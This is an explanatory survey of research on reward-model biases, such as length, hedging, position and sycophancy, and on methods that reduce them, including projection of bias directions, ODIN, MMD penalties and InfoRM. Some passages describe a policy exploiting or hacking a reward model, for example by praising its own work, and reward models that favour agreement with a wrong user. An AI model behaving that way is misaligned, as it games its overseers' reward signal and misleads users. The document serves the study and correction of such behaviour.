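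### Negation in a training sentence

A language model learns from a sentence by raising the probability of each word given the words before it. In "it is false that lists make an answer better", most of the words belong to the claim that the sentence denies. Training on this sentence correctly makes the model more likely to produce "lists make an answer better" after "it is false that". But the model uses many of the same weights when there is no denial, so this training could also make it more likely to produce the claim on its own.

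A toy model shows how the claim can spread. Suppose the model chooses between "better" and "worse" as the last word, with

log-odds of "better" = a + c·d

where d is 1 after "it is false that" and 0 otherwise. It starts with a = −2.2 and c = 0, so the probability of "better" is 10 percent in both contexts. Training on the denial alone raises a and c by equal amounts, because they have the same gradient. By the time "better" reaches 90 percent after the denial, a is 0 and c is 2.2. The probability of "better" at the end of the plain sentence "lists make an answer" has then risen from 10 to 50 percent, though the model never trained on that sentence. Adding plain sentences that end in "worse" would push a back down while c kept growing. Real networks have many more weights and may keep the two contexts further apart.

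The toy model does not show what happens to belief, because a model can become more likely to produce a claim without treating it as true. Direct evidence is limited. Slocum and colleagues, whose work on implanted facts the previous section described, report that training on documents marked as false raised models' belief in the claim, even though the models recognised the disclaimer when asked. This matches the toy model, in which a rises even though c reflects the denial.

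An older experiment tested whether a model can draw conclusions from denials. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. Half the sentences had the form "x is good" and half "x is not bad". For 70 percent of the subjects, the training data contained every true sentence of both kinds. For the others, the data contained only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and BERT had to infer the rest.

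BERT filled in a blanked-out adjective correctly for about 90 percent of the sentences it had trained on, including the denials, but for only 20 percent of the new ones. It had memorised individual denials without learning what followed from them. It did equally badly on new positive sentences, so the failure was not specific to negation.

Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as true or false, and it got every test sentence right. Comparing the two results somewhat overstates how much the labels helped, because choosing between two categories is easier than finding the right adjective. Even so, the perfect score on unseen sentences shows that BERT could learn negation when the labels depended on it.

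### Negation in the label

When a preference pair marks an answer as rejected, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes that answer's score down relative to the chosen one's, whatever words the rejected answer contains. The sign of the gradient encodes the rejection, and corrective pairs rely on this.

Language models can learn from a similar signal through an unlikelihood loss, which penalises a word the model should not produce:

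unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

This is the two-category cross-entropy from the first section with y = 0, where p is the probability the model gives to the unwanted word. The gradient pushes the word's score down with a strength of p, so the correction is strongest when the model is confidently wrong and weakens as the word becomes less likely. Ordinary next-word training on the same word would push its score up with a strength of 1 − p.

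Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, used this loss to teach BERT about negation. Each training example had two parts, an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia and an automatically negated copy with one word blanked out:

"Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___."

The loss lowered the probability of "soul" in the blank. The ordinary sentence has to come first because many negated sentences are true, and a model should not learn to avoid the last word of a true sentence. The method performed poorly without the ordinary sentence. To protect BERT's other knowledge, the researchers added examples without negation and penalised the model for changing its original predictions on them. They used 20,000 examples for each of the two objectives and made five passes over the data.

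On negated facts from four collections that the model had not trained on, its top prediction was the word ruled out by the negation in an average of 3.9 percent of cases, down from 9.0 percent. Training with only the penalty for changing predictions reduced this to 8.0 percent, so most of the gain came from the unlikelihood loss. Accuracy on the original facts hardly changed. For "iOS is not developed by", BERT's top answer changed from Apple to Microsoft.

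An unlikelihood label identifies a wrong answer without supplying a right one. Lowering the wrong answer's probability raises the probabilities of the other words in proportion to what they already were, so a second bias could replace the first. Later training can also undo much of the gain. After fine-tuning on RTE, a small inference dataset, the model trained with unlikelihood got 74.5 percent of examples with negation right, compared with 65.5 percent for ordinary BERT. After fine-tuning on the much larger SNLI and MultiNLI, its advantage was 1.8 and 0.3 points, respectively. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that training on the larger datasets erased what it had learned about negation.

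Researchers have since found other ways to make negation affect the loss. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation, which requires no human labels. This improved both models on nine benchmarks. Yoon and colleagues designed a loss that pushes the model further from its original answer the more confident it was in that answer. Their method reduced repeated answers and damaged general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

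### What is known about reward models

Preference pairs let a reward model learn from rejection, but the model may still misread a "not" inside an answer. The nearest thing to a test comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*. They altered prompts and answers from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They then checked how often reward models still preferred the better one. Three of the alterations involve negation, a verdict or an instruction to disregard something. The results below are for the seven models that output a score:

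| Alteration | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add "and true is true" or "and false is not true", five times | Six models lost 2 to 7 points, one gained 13 |
| Label each line of the better program "bad" and each line of the worse one "good" | Fell from 70–96 percent to 10–56 percent |
| Quote the better answer before the question, with an instruction to ignore it | Fell by 3 to 43 points |

The verdicts on the programs were written as comments, which don't affect what the code does. Adding "bad" to both programs changed accuracy by at most seven points for five of the seven models, so the large drop came mostly from the contrast between the two verdicts. A verdict written into an answer can therefore change the answer's score much as a training label would, and a policy could exploit this by praising its own work.

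Telling the models to ignore a quotation also did not stop it from affecting their judgements. The quoted text was the better answer, so the fall in accuracy means that the models chose it less often. They may have taken "ignore" as a sign that the text was bad, or they may have penalised the answer for repeating the prompt. Either way, a developer should not assume that an instruction such as "ignore the length of the answer" would work.

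Wu and colleagues reduced these problems by training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On hard chat questions, the average accuracy loss fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. This training needs accurate paraphrases, because one that dropped a "not" would teach the model to give opposite claims similar scores.

*reWordBench* does not test the more basic ability to change a score when "not" reverses the meaning of an answer, and direct evidence on that ability is missing. The closest evidence comes from learned evaluation metrics, which are networks that score a generated text by comparing it with a reference text. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes such metrics as insensitive to negation. Fine-tuning on negated sentences made the paper's own metric far better at detecting negation,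 without making it worse at detecting other changes.

A similar remedy might work for reward models. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, negation nearly always changed the relative scores of the two words. A language model computes those scores from its final hidden state, so the information is available to a reward head that uses the same state. Preference pairs in which a "not" decides the better answer could teach the head to use that information.

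No one seems to have directly tested whether stating that a bias is wrong can correct a reward model. A developer could train the base model on texts asserting that lists do not improve an answer, then build a reward model from it and measure the reward model's preference for lists. The evidence from language models suggests that such texts could even strengthen the association between lists and good answers.

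## Can a bias be projected out of a reward model without retraining it?

A developer who finds a bias in a finished reward model can try to delete it by removing one direction from the model's representations. Fein and colleagues tried this on five reward models. It removed most of the hedging bias and, in most cases, most of the length bias, but it had uneven effects on position bias and failed on sycophancy. The method still needs examples with and without the feature, about 500 from most of the datasets in the study, which is close to the number of corrective examples Bharadwaj and colleagues used for each bias. But it uses them only to compute averages, so there is no training run.

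### Subtracting a direction

The method works on h, the final hidden state at the last token, just before the reward head. Fein and colleagues run the reward model on answers that have the feature and on matched answers that lack it, and average h within each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction p:

p = (mean h with the feature − mean h without it) / length of that difference

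They then subtract each representation's component along p before passing it to the reward head:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

Here α is the strength of the projection, and α = 1 removes the whole component.

Suppose representations have only two coordinates. Concise answers average (2, 1) and verbose answers average (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). A reward head with weights w = (2, 1) scores the average concise answer at 5 and the average verbose answer at 15. The two averages have components of 2 and 7 along p. Subtracting these components moves both averages to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 1. With α = 0.5, the gap of 10 would shrink to 5. With α = 1.5, it would overcorrect to −5.

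The projection can also weaken legitimate features. Suppose a better answer's first coordinate is higher by 1. This raises the score by 2 before the projection but by only 0.8 afterwards, because the direction for quality overlaps with p. If that direction were perpendicular to p, the projection would not reduce quality's effect on the score.

With a linear reward head, a developer can get the same scores by leaving h unchanged and replacing w with w − α(w·p)p, which is (0.8, −0.6) in the example. The method is therefore a small edit to the last layer. It makes the weights perpendicular to the spurious direction by direct calculation, whereas retraining the last layer has to reach that condition by learning from data. The layers beneath still encode the feature.

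### What erasing a direction guarantees

The idea grew out of attempts to remove gender from word representations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues then used for amnesic probing. The method repeats probing and projecting until no linear classifier beats guessing. In that paper, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85 percent.

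Each round can damage other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single projection along the difference of means removes as much bias as 10 to 15 rounds and disturbs the rest of the representation less. Fein and colleagues apply this projection to reward models. Its main weakness is that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group.

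*LEACE* (2023) shows why one projection is enough. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. If two groups have the same mean, every linear predictor gives them the same average output, and none can predict the group better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. The converse also holds, so equal means are both necessary and sufficient for linear erasure.

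The paper also derives the erasure that changes the representations least, which is usually not the plain projection. In its example, a coordinate X1 and an attribute Z are independent and each equal to +1 or −1, and a second coordinate is X2 = X1 + Z. Setting X2 to zero erases Z with a mean squared change of 2. Replacing X2 with X1 erases Z just as completely with a mean squared change of only 1, because it keeps the part of X2 that came from X1.

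The guarantee is useful for a reward model with a linear head, because nothing nonlinear comes after the final hidden state. The nonlinear network's 85 percent accuracy therefore matters little here. Projection at full strength makes the average score difference between the two groups of examples used to build p exactly zero.

But reward models are used to rank answers, and equal average scores do not guarantee equal rankings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that after erasure, a linear score can still separate the groups under ranking measures. Suppose four verbose answers score 1, 1, 1 and −3, while every concise answer scores 0. Both groups average zero, yet the verbose answer beats the concise one in three of four comparisons, a skew rate of 75 percent.

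The guarantee also covers only the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unpredictable across a set of biographies but still predictable among the nurses. A retrained classifier can then use the gender information that remains. In the *LEACE* experiments, a classifier recognised men's and women's true professions at different rates, with an average gap of 0.198. Erasing gender from the representations of the biographies cut the gap to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased representations brought it back up to 0.158.

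Erasing an unwanted feature lowers accuracy most when the feature is correlated with the right answer. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of tweets written in two dialects of English. When dialect was unrelated to sentiment, erasing it lowered accuracy from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent of the positive tweets came from one dialect, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. Some of that drop came from losing dialect as a shortcut, but accuracy was 75 percent when dialect was both uninformative and erased, so the projection probably removed information about sentiment too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) explains theoretically how nullspace projection does this damage.

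A better choice of projection could limit the loss. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) derives a projection that erases a concept while keeping the representation's covariance with the task label unchanged. Preserving this covariance makes a difference when the last layer is frozen, as it is in a reward model corrected after training, but the paper proves that it makes none if the developer then refits that layer without regularisation. The method requires the concept and the label to lie along different directions, and sycophancy may not meet that condition.

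### Five reward models before any correction

The oldest of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested dates from 2023 and builds on DeBERTa, a small language model of an earlier generation. Three are recent Skywork models, one based on Llama and two on Qwen. The fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and is based on Llama. Before any correction, they had these results, in percent except for the loss from hedging, which is in percentage points:

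| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

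The length test used school mathematics problems. Each had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a rewritten version of the correct answer that averaged 477. DeBERTa could not tell right from wrong when the answers had similar lengths, but it chose the correct answer 84 percent of the time when that answer was the long version. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often chose a wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the new bias looks like the overcorrection that one-sided corrective pairs can produce. Part of the penalty may be justified, since padding a solution to nearly three times its length can make it worse in other ways.

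To test the effect of hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. The models also preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. On one set of math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged version of a wrong answer 0.7 percent of the time.

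The position of the correct option also affected every model's accuracy. When Fein and colleagues moved it among positions A to D, accuracy deviated by 2 to 28 percent, although on some datasets the standard deviation was below one point. When the options appeared in running text instead, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, while the other models generally did better if it came first.

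To measure sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a model got right on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models switched to the user's answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. When the suggestion was correct, DeBERTa chose the right answer only 60 percent of the time, even though it had got these questions right without a suggestion.

The last bias is a sensitivity to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models:

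style score for model m = (log-probability under m / bytes) − median of the same quantity for the other nine models

The correlations between these scores and the rewards were weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value. Every reward model had its largest positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ranging from 0.18 for DeBERTa to 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The reward models did not simply inherit this pattern from their base models, because none of the five builds on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B gave slightly lower rewards to answers typical of its own base model. The measure does not control for quality, so answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may simply be better.

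### Results of the projection

Projecting out the length direction cut DeBERTa's accuracy gap between verbose and concise answers from 34 points to less than one. The gap narrowed because accuracy on verbose answers fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, so the model's apparent skill had come entirely from length. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, with no loss on concise ones. Skywork-Llama-8B gained only two points.

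The loss of accuracy from hedging shrank to less than two points in the four newer models and reversed in DeBERTa. After the projection, the models' preference between direct and hedged answers also generally depended more on whether they got the question right. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored the direct version of a correct answer above its hedged version more than 98 percent of the time, whether or not it got the question right. After the projection, it did so 65 percent of the time on questions it got right and 34 percent on those it got wrong. The original preference for direct answers seems to have masked a useful signal. There were exceptions, such as Skywork-Qwen-8B, which still tended to score direct answers higher on mathematics questions it got wrong.

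Position bias was harder to correct. DeBERTa's standard deviation across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on the mathematics questions, but Skywork-Llama-8B's multiple-choice results hardly changed on any dataset. In running text, the gap between the first and last positions grew in a few cases.

Full strength did most harm in the test of stated confidence. The researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They then correlated that choice with whether the model could answer the question. A well-calibrated model should favour high confidence only where it knows the answer. These are the correlations before and after projecting out the directions for the three confidence levels:

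| Reward model | Before | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full projection doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced that of the two Llama-based models by more than 60 percent. Those two had been the best calibrated, so their preference for confident answers already reflected knowledge, and projection removed that knowledge along with the preference. A developer therefore has to choose α separately for each model, using questions with known answers.

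The projections reduced general accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench 2, the average over the five models fell from 70.1 percent to 69.3 percent at worst, and it stayed there when several projections were combined. The largest loss among the newer models was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B. These small losses are better evidence that accuracy held up than the test Fein and colleagues report, which found the corrected models statistically no worse than the originals. That test allowed a margin of five points, about the spread between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

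Projecting out the directions also had some effect on data unlike those used to find them. The length direction came from mathematics problems, but removing it reduced DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer models the correlation rose slightly, for example from 0.27 to 0.31 in Skywork-Llama-8B, because the projection was undoing a penalty on long answers. In 257 cases where projecting out the hedging direction changed the preferred answer, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers at 3.3 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.4 for the previously preferred ones.

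A projection can also shrink the whole range of rewards. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the combined projections cut the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 10.7 to 5.5. Policy training weighs rewards against a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the starting policy. If a developer kept the old β with these smaller rewards, the policy would stay closer to its starting point, and the developer could mistake weaker optimisation for successful debiasing.

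### Choosing among 64 answers

Best-of-N comes closer to actual use, and changes in scale do not affect it. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model, for 512 prompts from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. They built a new length direction for this test from the longest and shortest answers to 293 other prompts. The win rate compares the answers that each reward model selected after the projection with those it had selected before, adjusted for length, so 50 percent means no change:

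| Reward model | Within-prompt length correlation, before | After | Win rate after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 46.2% |

The correlation with length moved towards zero in every model, and four of the five selected slightly better answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B selected significantly worse answers even though its correlation was almost zero, and Lamparth and colleagues later argued that standard tests can hide failures of this kind. On mathematics problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but the entire gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

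Pooled and within-prompt correlations between reward and length need separate checks because a correction can reduce one without reducing the other. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2025) estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts and subtracts the estimate. It cut the average pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average absolute correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The projection reduced the within-prompt average to 0.04.

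### Why sycophancy resisted

Fein and colleagues built the sycophancy direction from answers that agreed with a user's suggestion and answers that did not. The effect of projecting it out varied widely between models and datasets. Averaged over all 20 combinations, agreement with a user's wrong suggestion fell only from 44 to 38 percent on questions that the model could answer by itself. On questions that it got wrong by itself, the rate at which a correct suggestion led it to the right answer fell from 51 to 27 percent. The projection removed about four times as much useful agreement as harmful agreement. In one case, AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, harmful agreement rose from 76 to 89 percent while useful agreement fell from 96 to 28 percent.

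Some loss was unavoidable. If a reward model adds a bonus to any answer that agrees with the user, the bonus makes its scores less accurate when the user is wrong and more accurate when the user has better information than the model. Deleting the bonus removes both effects. By the Bayesian standard from the section on sources, a user's suggestion should count for more when the model is uncertain and for less when it has good evidence. Subtracting a direction for agreement cannot make the weight given to agreement depend on the model's certainty.

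A more selective correction would need a direction that separates agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training linear classifiers on the final hidden states of five models. The classifiers' AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 and was below 0.62 for four of the models. Apparently, no direction in the final layer separates the two kinds of agreement cleanly enough to remove only one.

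Other layers may be more promising. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed difference-of-means directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement at every layer of several language models. The directions were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell below 0.2 in middle layers. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that certain attention heads, the components that move information between words, were more steerable than other parts of the model. Both papers studied models that generate text, and preference training might erase the distinction between sycophantic and genuine agreement in a reward model built on one.

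There is also one success with a linear method inside a reward model. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations. They then subtracted its output S from the reward:

new reward = reward − λS

Projection has nearly the same form, since it subtracts α(w·p)(p·h) from the score. But in a projection the reward head determines the size of the penalty, while Papadatos and Freedman could choose λ. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

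Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty on requests for feedback on 300 poems, in which the user claimed to like or dislike the poem. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the penalty. This is consistent with the failure on factual questions, because a user's liking for a poem gives the model much less useful information than a suggested answer to a question does. They did not measure whether the penalty also suppressed justified agreement.

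### Low and high complexity

Fein and colleagues divide biases into low-complexity ones (length, hedging and position), which a linear correction can handle, and high-complexity ones (sycophancy and model style), which resist it. They present this division as a description of which corrections worked, so using it to predict anything about a new bias requires separate evidence. They sought that evidence with nullspace projection, measuring how well a linear classifier could detect each bias before and after they removed one direction.

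The evidence is mixed. For length, the AUC fell from 0.84–1.00 before projection to mostly near 0.5 afterwards, as expected of a feature that lies along one direction. For style, it fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which is not very different from the fall for position, from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54. The study doesn't report any attempt to project a style direction out of the rewards, so the claim that style resists correction rests mainly on the argument that style and content are hard to separate. The sycophancy figures measure something different from the others, because they compare harmful with useful agreement. The equivalent test for length would measure whether the model separates padding from helpful detail.

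A bias's category can also depend on the model. Length was still detectable in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (AUC 0.77) after one direction was removed, so that model probably encodes length along several directions. Projection greatly reduced position bias in DeBERTa but barely changed it in Skywork-Llama-8B.

The amount of useful information a feature carries may predict the effect of removing it better than the feature's complexity does. The length test held correctness fixed, so verbosity carried little useful information and removing it did little harm. Agreement with the user is often informative because users are often right. Removing stated confidence helped the models that had rewarded it indiscriminately but harmed those that had rewarded it when it was warranted. A developer considering a projection should therefore test it both on cases where the feature points to the right answer and on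 cases where it misleads.

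## Can a reward model be trained so that it never relies on the bias?

Developers can leave the preference data unchanged and modify the loss so that relying on an unwanted feature increases it. This has weakened biases towards length, formatting and stock phrases of agreement, but no method so far guarantees that a real reward model ignores them. Most methods work only on a bias that someone has identified in advance. Many also require scores to be statistically independent of the feature. If better answers tend to have more of the feature, the model may have to penalise the feature to meet this requirement.

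### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear heads on the same representation, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). With R = r_Q + r_L, training minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(R_chosen − R_rejected) + |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length) + |w_Q·w_L|

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the sum of the two outputs, so the length head can account for the part of the annotators' choices that length explains. The second term pushes the correlation between the quality output and length towards zero, and the third pushes the length output's correlation with length towards one. The last term keeps the two heads' weights perpendicular. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality output, r_Q.

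The method almost eliminated the correlation it targeted, between reward and length. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 22,000 examples, the Kendall rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

The results look weaker when split by length. The model's preference matched the annotators' 82.4 percent of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, down from 86.8, and 45.4 percent of the time when they had chosen the shorter one, up from 39.3 but still worse than guessing. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because the longer answers may have been easier to recognise as better. But the penalty also has a loophole, because it computes correlations across a batch, separately for chosen and rejected answers. It therefore mostly compares answers to different prompts rather than the two answers to the same prompt.

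A score can have zero correlation with length and still always favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose an answer's length is m + d, where m is the typical length for its prompt and d is the answer's deviation from m, uncorrelated with m. The score d − k·m has both properties if k is the variance of d divided by the variance of m.

### Equal scores with and without the feature

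A more general aim is counterfactual invariance, which means that a score stays the same if only the unwanted feature changes. Training for this directly would need pairs of answers that differ in nothing else, and such pairs are hard to make for a feature like length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore penalise a symptom. They sort answers into bins by the feature, such as short, medium and long, and push the distribution of scores to be the same in every bin:

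loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

The first term is the usual preference loss. The second is the sum of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) over all pairs of bins, weighted by λ. MMD measures how far apart two distributions are by searching a large family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between them. It can detect patterns that a correlation misses, such as higher scores for answers of medium length.

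Equal score distributions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to lists and −1 to prose on cookery questions, and the reverse on history questions. If the two topics are equally common and have the same share of lists, then lists and prose have identical score distributions, so the penalty is zero even though rewriting any list as prose changes its score by 2.

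The unconditional version of the penalty compares all answers, while the conditional version compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. Suppose a phrase opens 80 percent of chosen answers and 20 percent of rejected ones, and a perfect reward model scores every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0. Answers with the phrase then average 0.8 and the others 0.2, so the unconditional version penalises the perfect model, but the conditional version does not.

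Wang and colleagues used these proportions to test sycophancy, with "Yes, you are right." as the phrase. They trained policies with each reward model and sampled 50 answers per prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7 percent of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6 percent with the unconditional penalty and 19.8 percent with the conditional one.

This measure can exaggerate the improvement. If every answer independently had a 97 percent chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it on only 22 percent of prompts. The user also suggested the correct answer in every prompt, so the test measures a habit of wording, not whether the policy agrees with mistakes.

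In another experiment, the researchers filtered sets of reviews so that every positive one was linked to a particular concept, such as food. They then measured how far a trained policy leaned towards one verdict when the concept appeared (0 means no lean), and how often it judged such reviews correctly. These are averages over three concepts per dataset, ignoring the direction of the lean:

| Reviews | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional |
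|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB films | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

Both penalties reduced the bias every time, and the conditional one reduced it most. But on film reviews, the policy trained with the conditional penalty did little better than guessing, and random guessing would show no bias. The ordinary policy's 70 percent on Yelp is also surprisingly low for an 8-billion-parameter model that only has to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so a weak baseline may account for part of the gain.

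### Limiting what the representation keeps

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to avoid naming the bias at all. They insert an information bottleneck, a compressed representation S between the input X and the predicted preference Y, and train it to maximise

objective = I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

I(A; B) is mutual information, the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The first term favours an S that predicts the annotators' choices. The second penalises any further information about the input in S, and β sets how strong this penalty is. In practice, the network adds random noise to S, and a penalty keeps S close to pure noise unless a detail of the input improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

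A bottleneck removes features that predict the annotators' choices poorly, whether or not they are legitimate, so it can keep a spurious feature that predicts those choices well in the training data. Suppose a spurious feature matches the choice in 80 percent of pairs and a sign of real quality matches it in 75 percent, and the two are independent once the choice is known. Keeping the spurious feature adds 0.28 bits to the first term, with a penalty of 0.72β. Keeping the sign of quality adds at most 0.19 bits, with a penalty of 0.81β. With β = 0.3, the best option is to keep the spurious feature and drop the sign of quality.

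Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in a simulation that used a larger reward model in place of human judges. They trained policies with reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's score from the simulated judge eventually fell while the score it was trained on kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. This is good evidence that InfoRM's bottleneck makes a reward model harder to exploit, but it does not show which features the model stopped using.

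The bottleneck can also help developers notice when a policy exploits the reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), answers that did so were outliers in the compressed representation, far from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues measure this distance, adjusted for how much the original answers vary in each direction, and penalise it while training the policy. But if a policy already flattered users before reinforcement learning, its flattering answers would not be outliers.

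### Penalising information about a named bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that InfoRM cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because its objective does not refer to one. Their own objective does:

objective = I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(preference; b)

Here "preference" is the reward model's prediction of which answer wins, and b is a label for the bias, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss optimises the first term. The second term penalises any information that the prediction shares with b, including nonlinear relations that a correlation would miss.

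Nobody can compute the second term exactly, so the method estimates it with a small classifier q, which tries to predict b from Δh, the difference between the two answers' hidden states:

penalty = average over pairs i of [log q(b_i | Δh_i) − average over pairs j of log q(b_j | Δh_i)]

The penalty compares how well q predicts a pair's own label with how well the same prediction fits the labels of all pairs in the batch. If both labels are equally common and q always gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.10. If q can only guess, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving q and changing the reward model so that q predicts the labels less accurately.

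If the hidden states contain no information about b, the scores can't contain any either. Removing that information would be more thorough than a projection, which leaves the feature encoded in the layers below. The result depends on q, though, since a two-layer classifier may miss information that a stronger one would find.

To test the method on sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 20, 40 or 80 percent of their training pairs. Within those pairs, the phrase went to the chosen answer 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time. Only the 70 percent setting teaches a model to favour the phrase, so the table gives accuracy in that setting, first on normal test pairs and then after the researchers had added the phrase to the rejected answers:

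| Training pairs with the phrase | Ordinary: normal | Ordinary: phrase added | InfoRM: normal | InfoRM: phrase added | Li: normal | Li: phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| 40% | 84.4 | 82.6 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 79.7 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

The bias was weak even in the ordinary model. With the phrase added, that model dropped about two points at the lower contamination levels and 6.7 points at the highest. At the highest level, the new penalty reduced the drop to 1.0 point, and InfoRM reduced it to 2.4 points without using any information about the phrase. InfoRM has a bottleneck, which tends to discard a feature that matches the label only 70 percent of the time.

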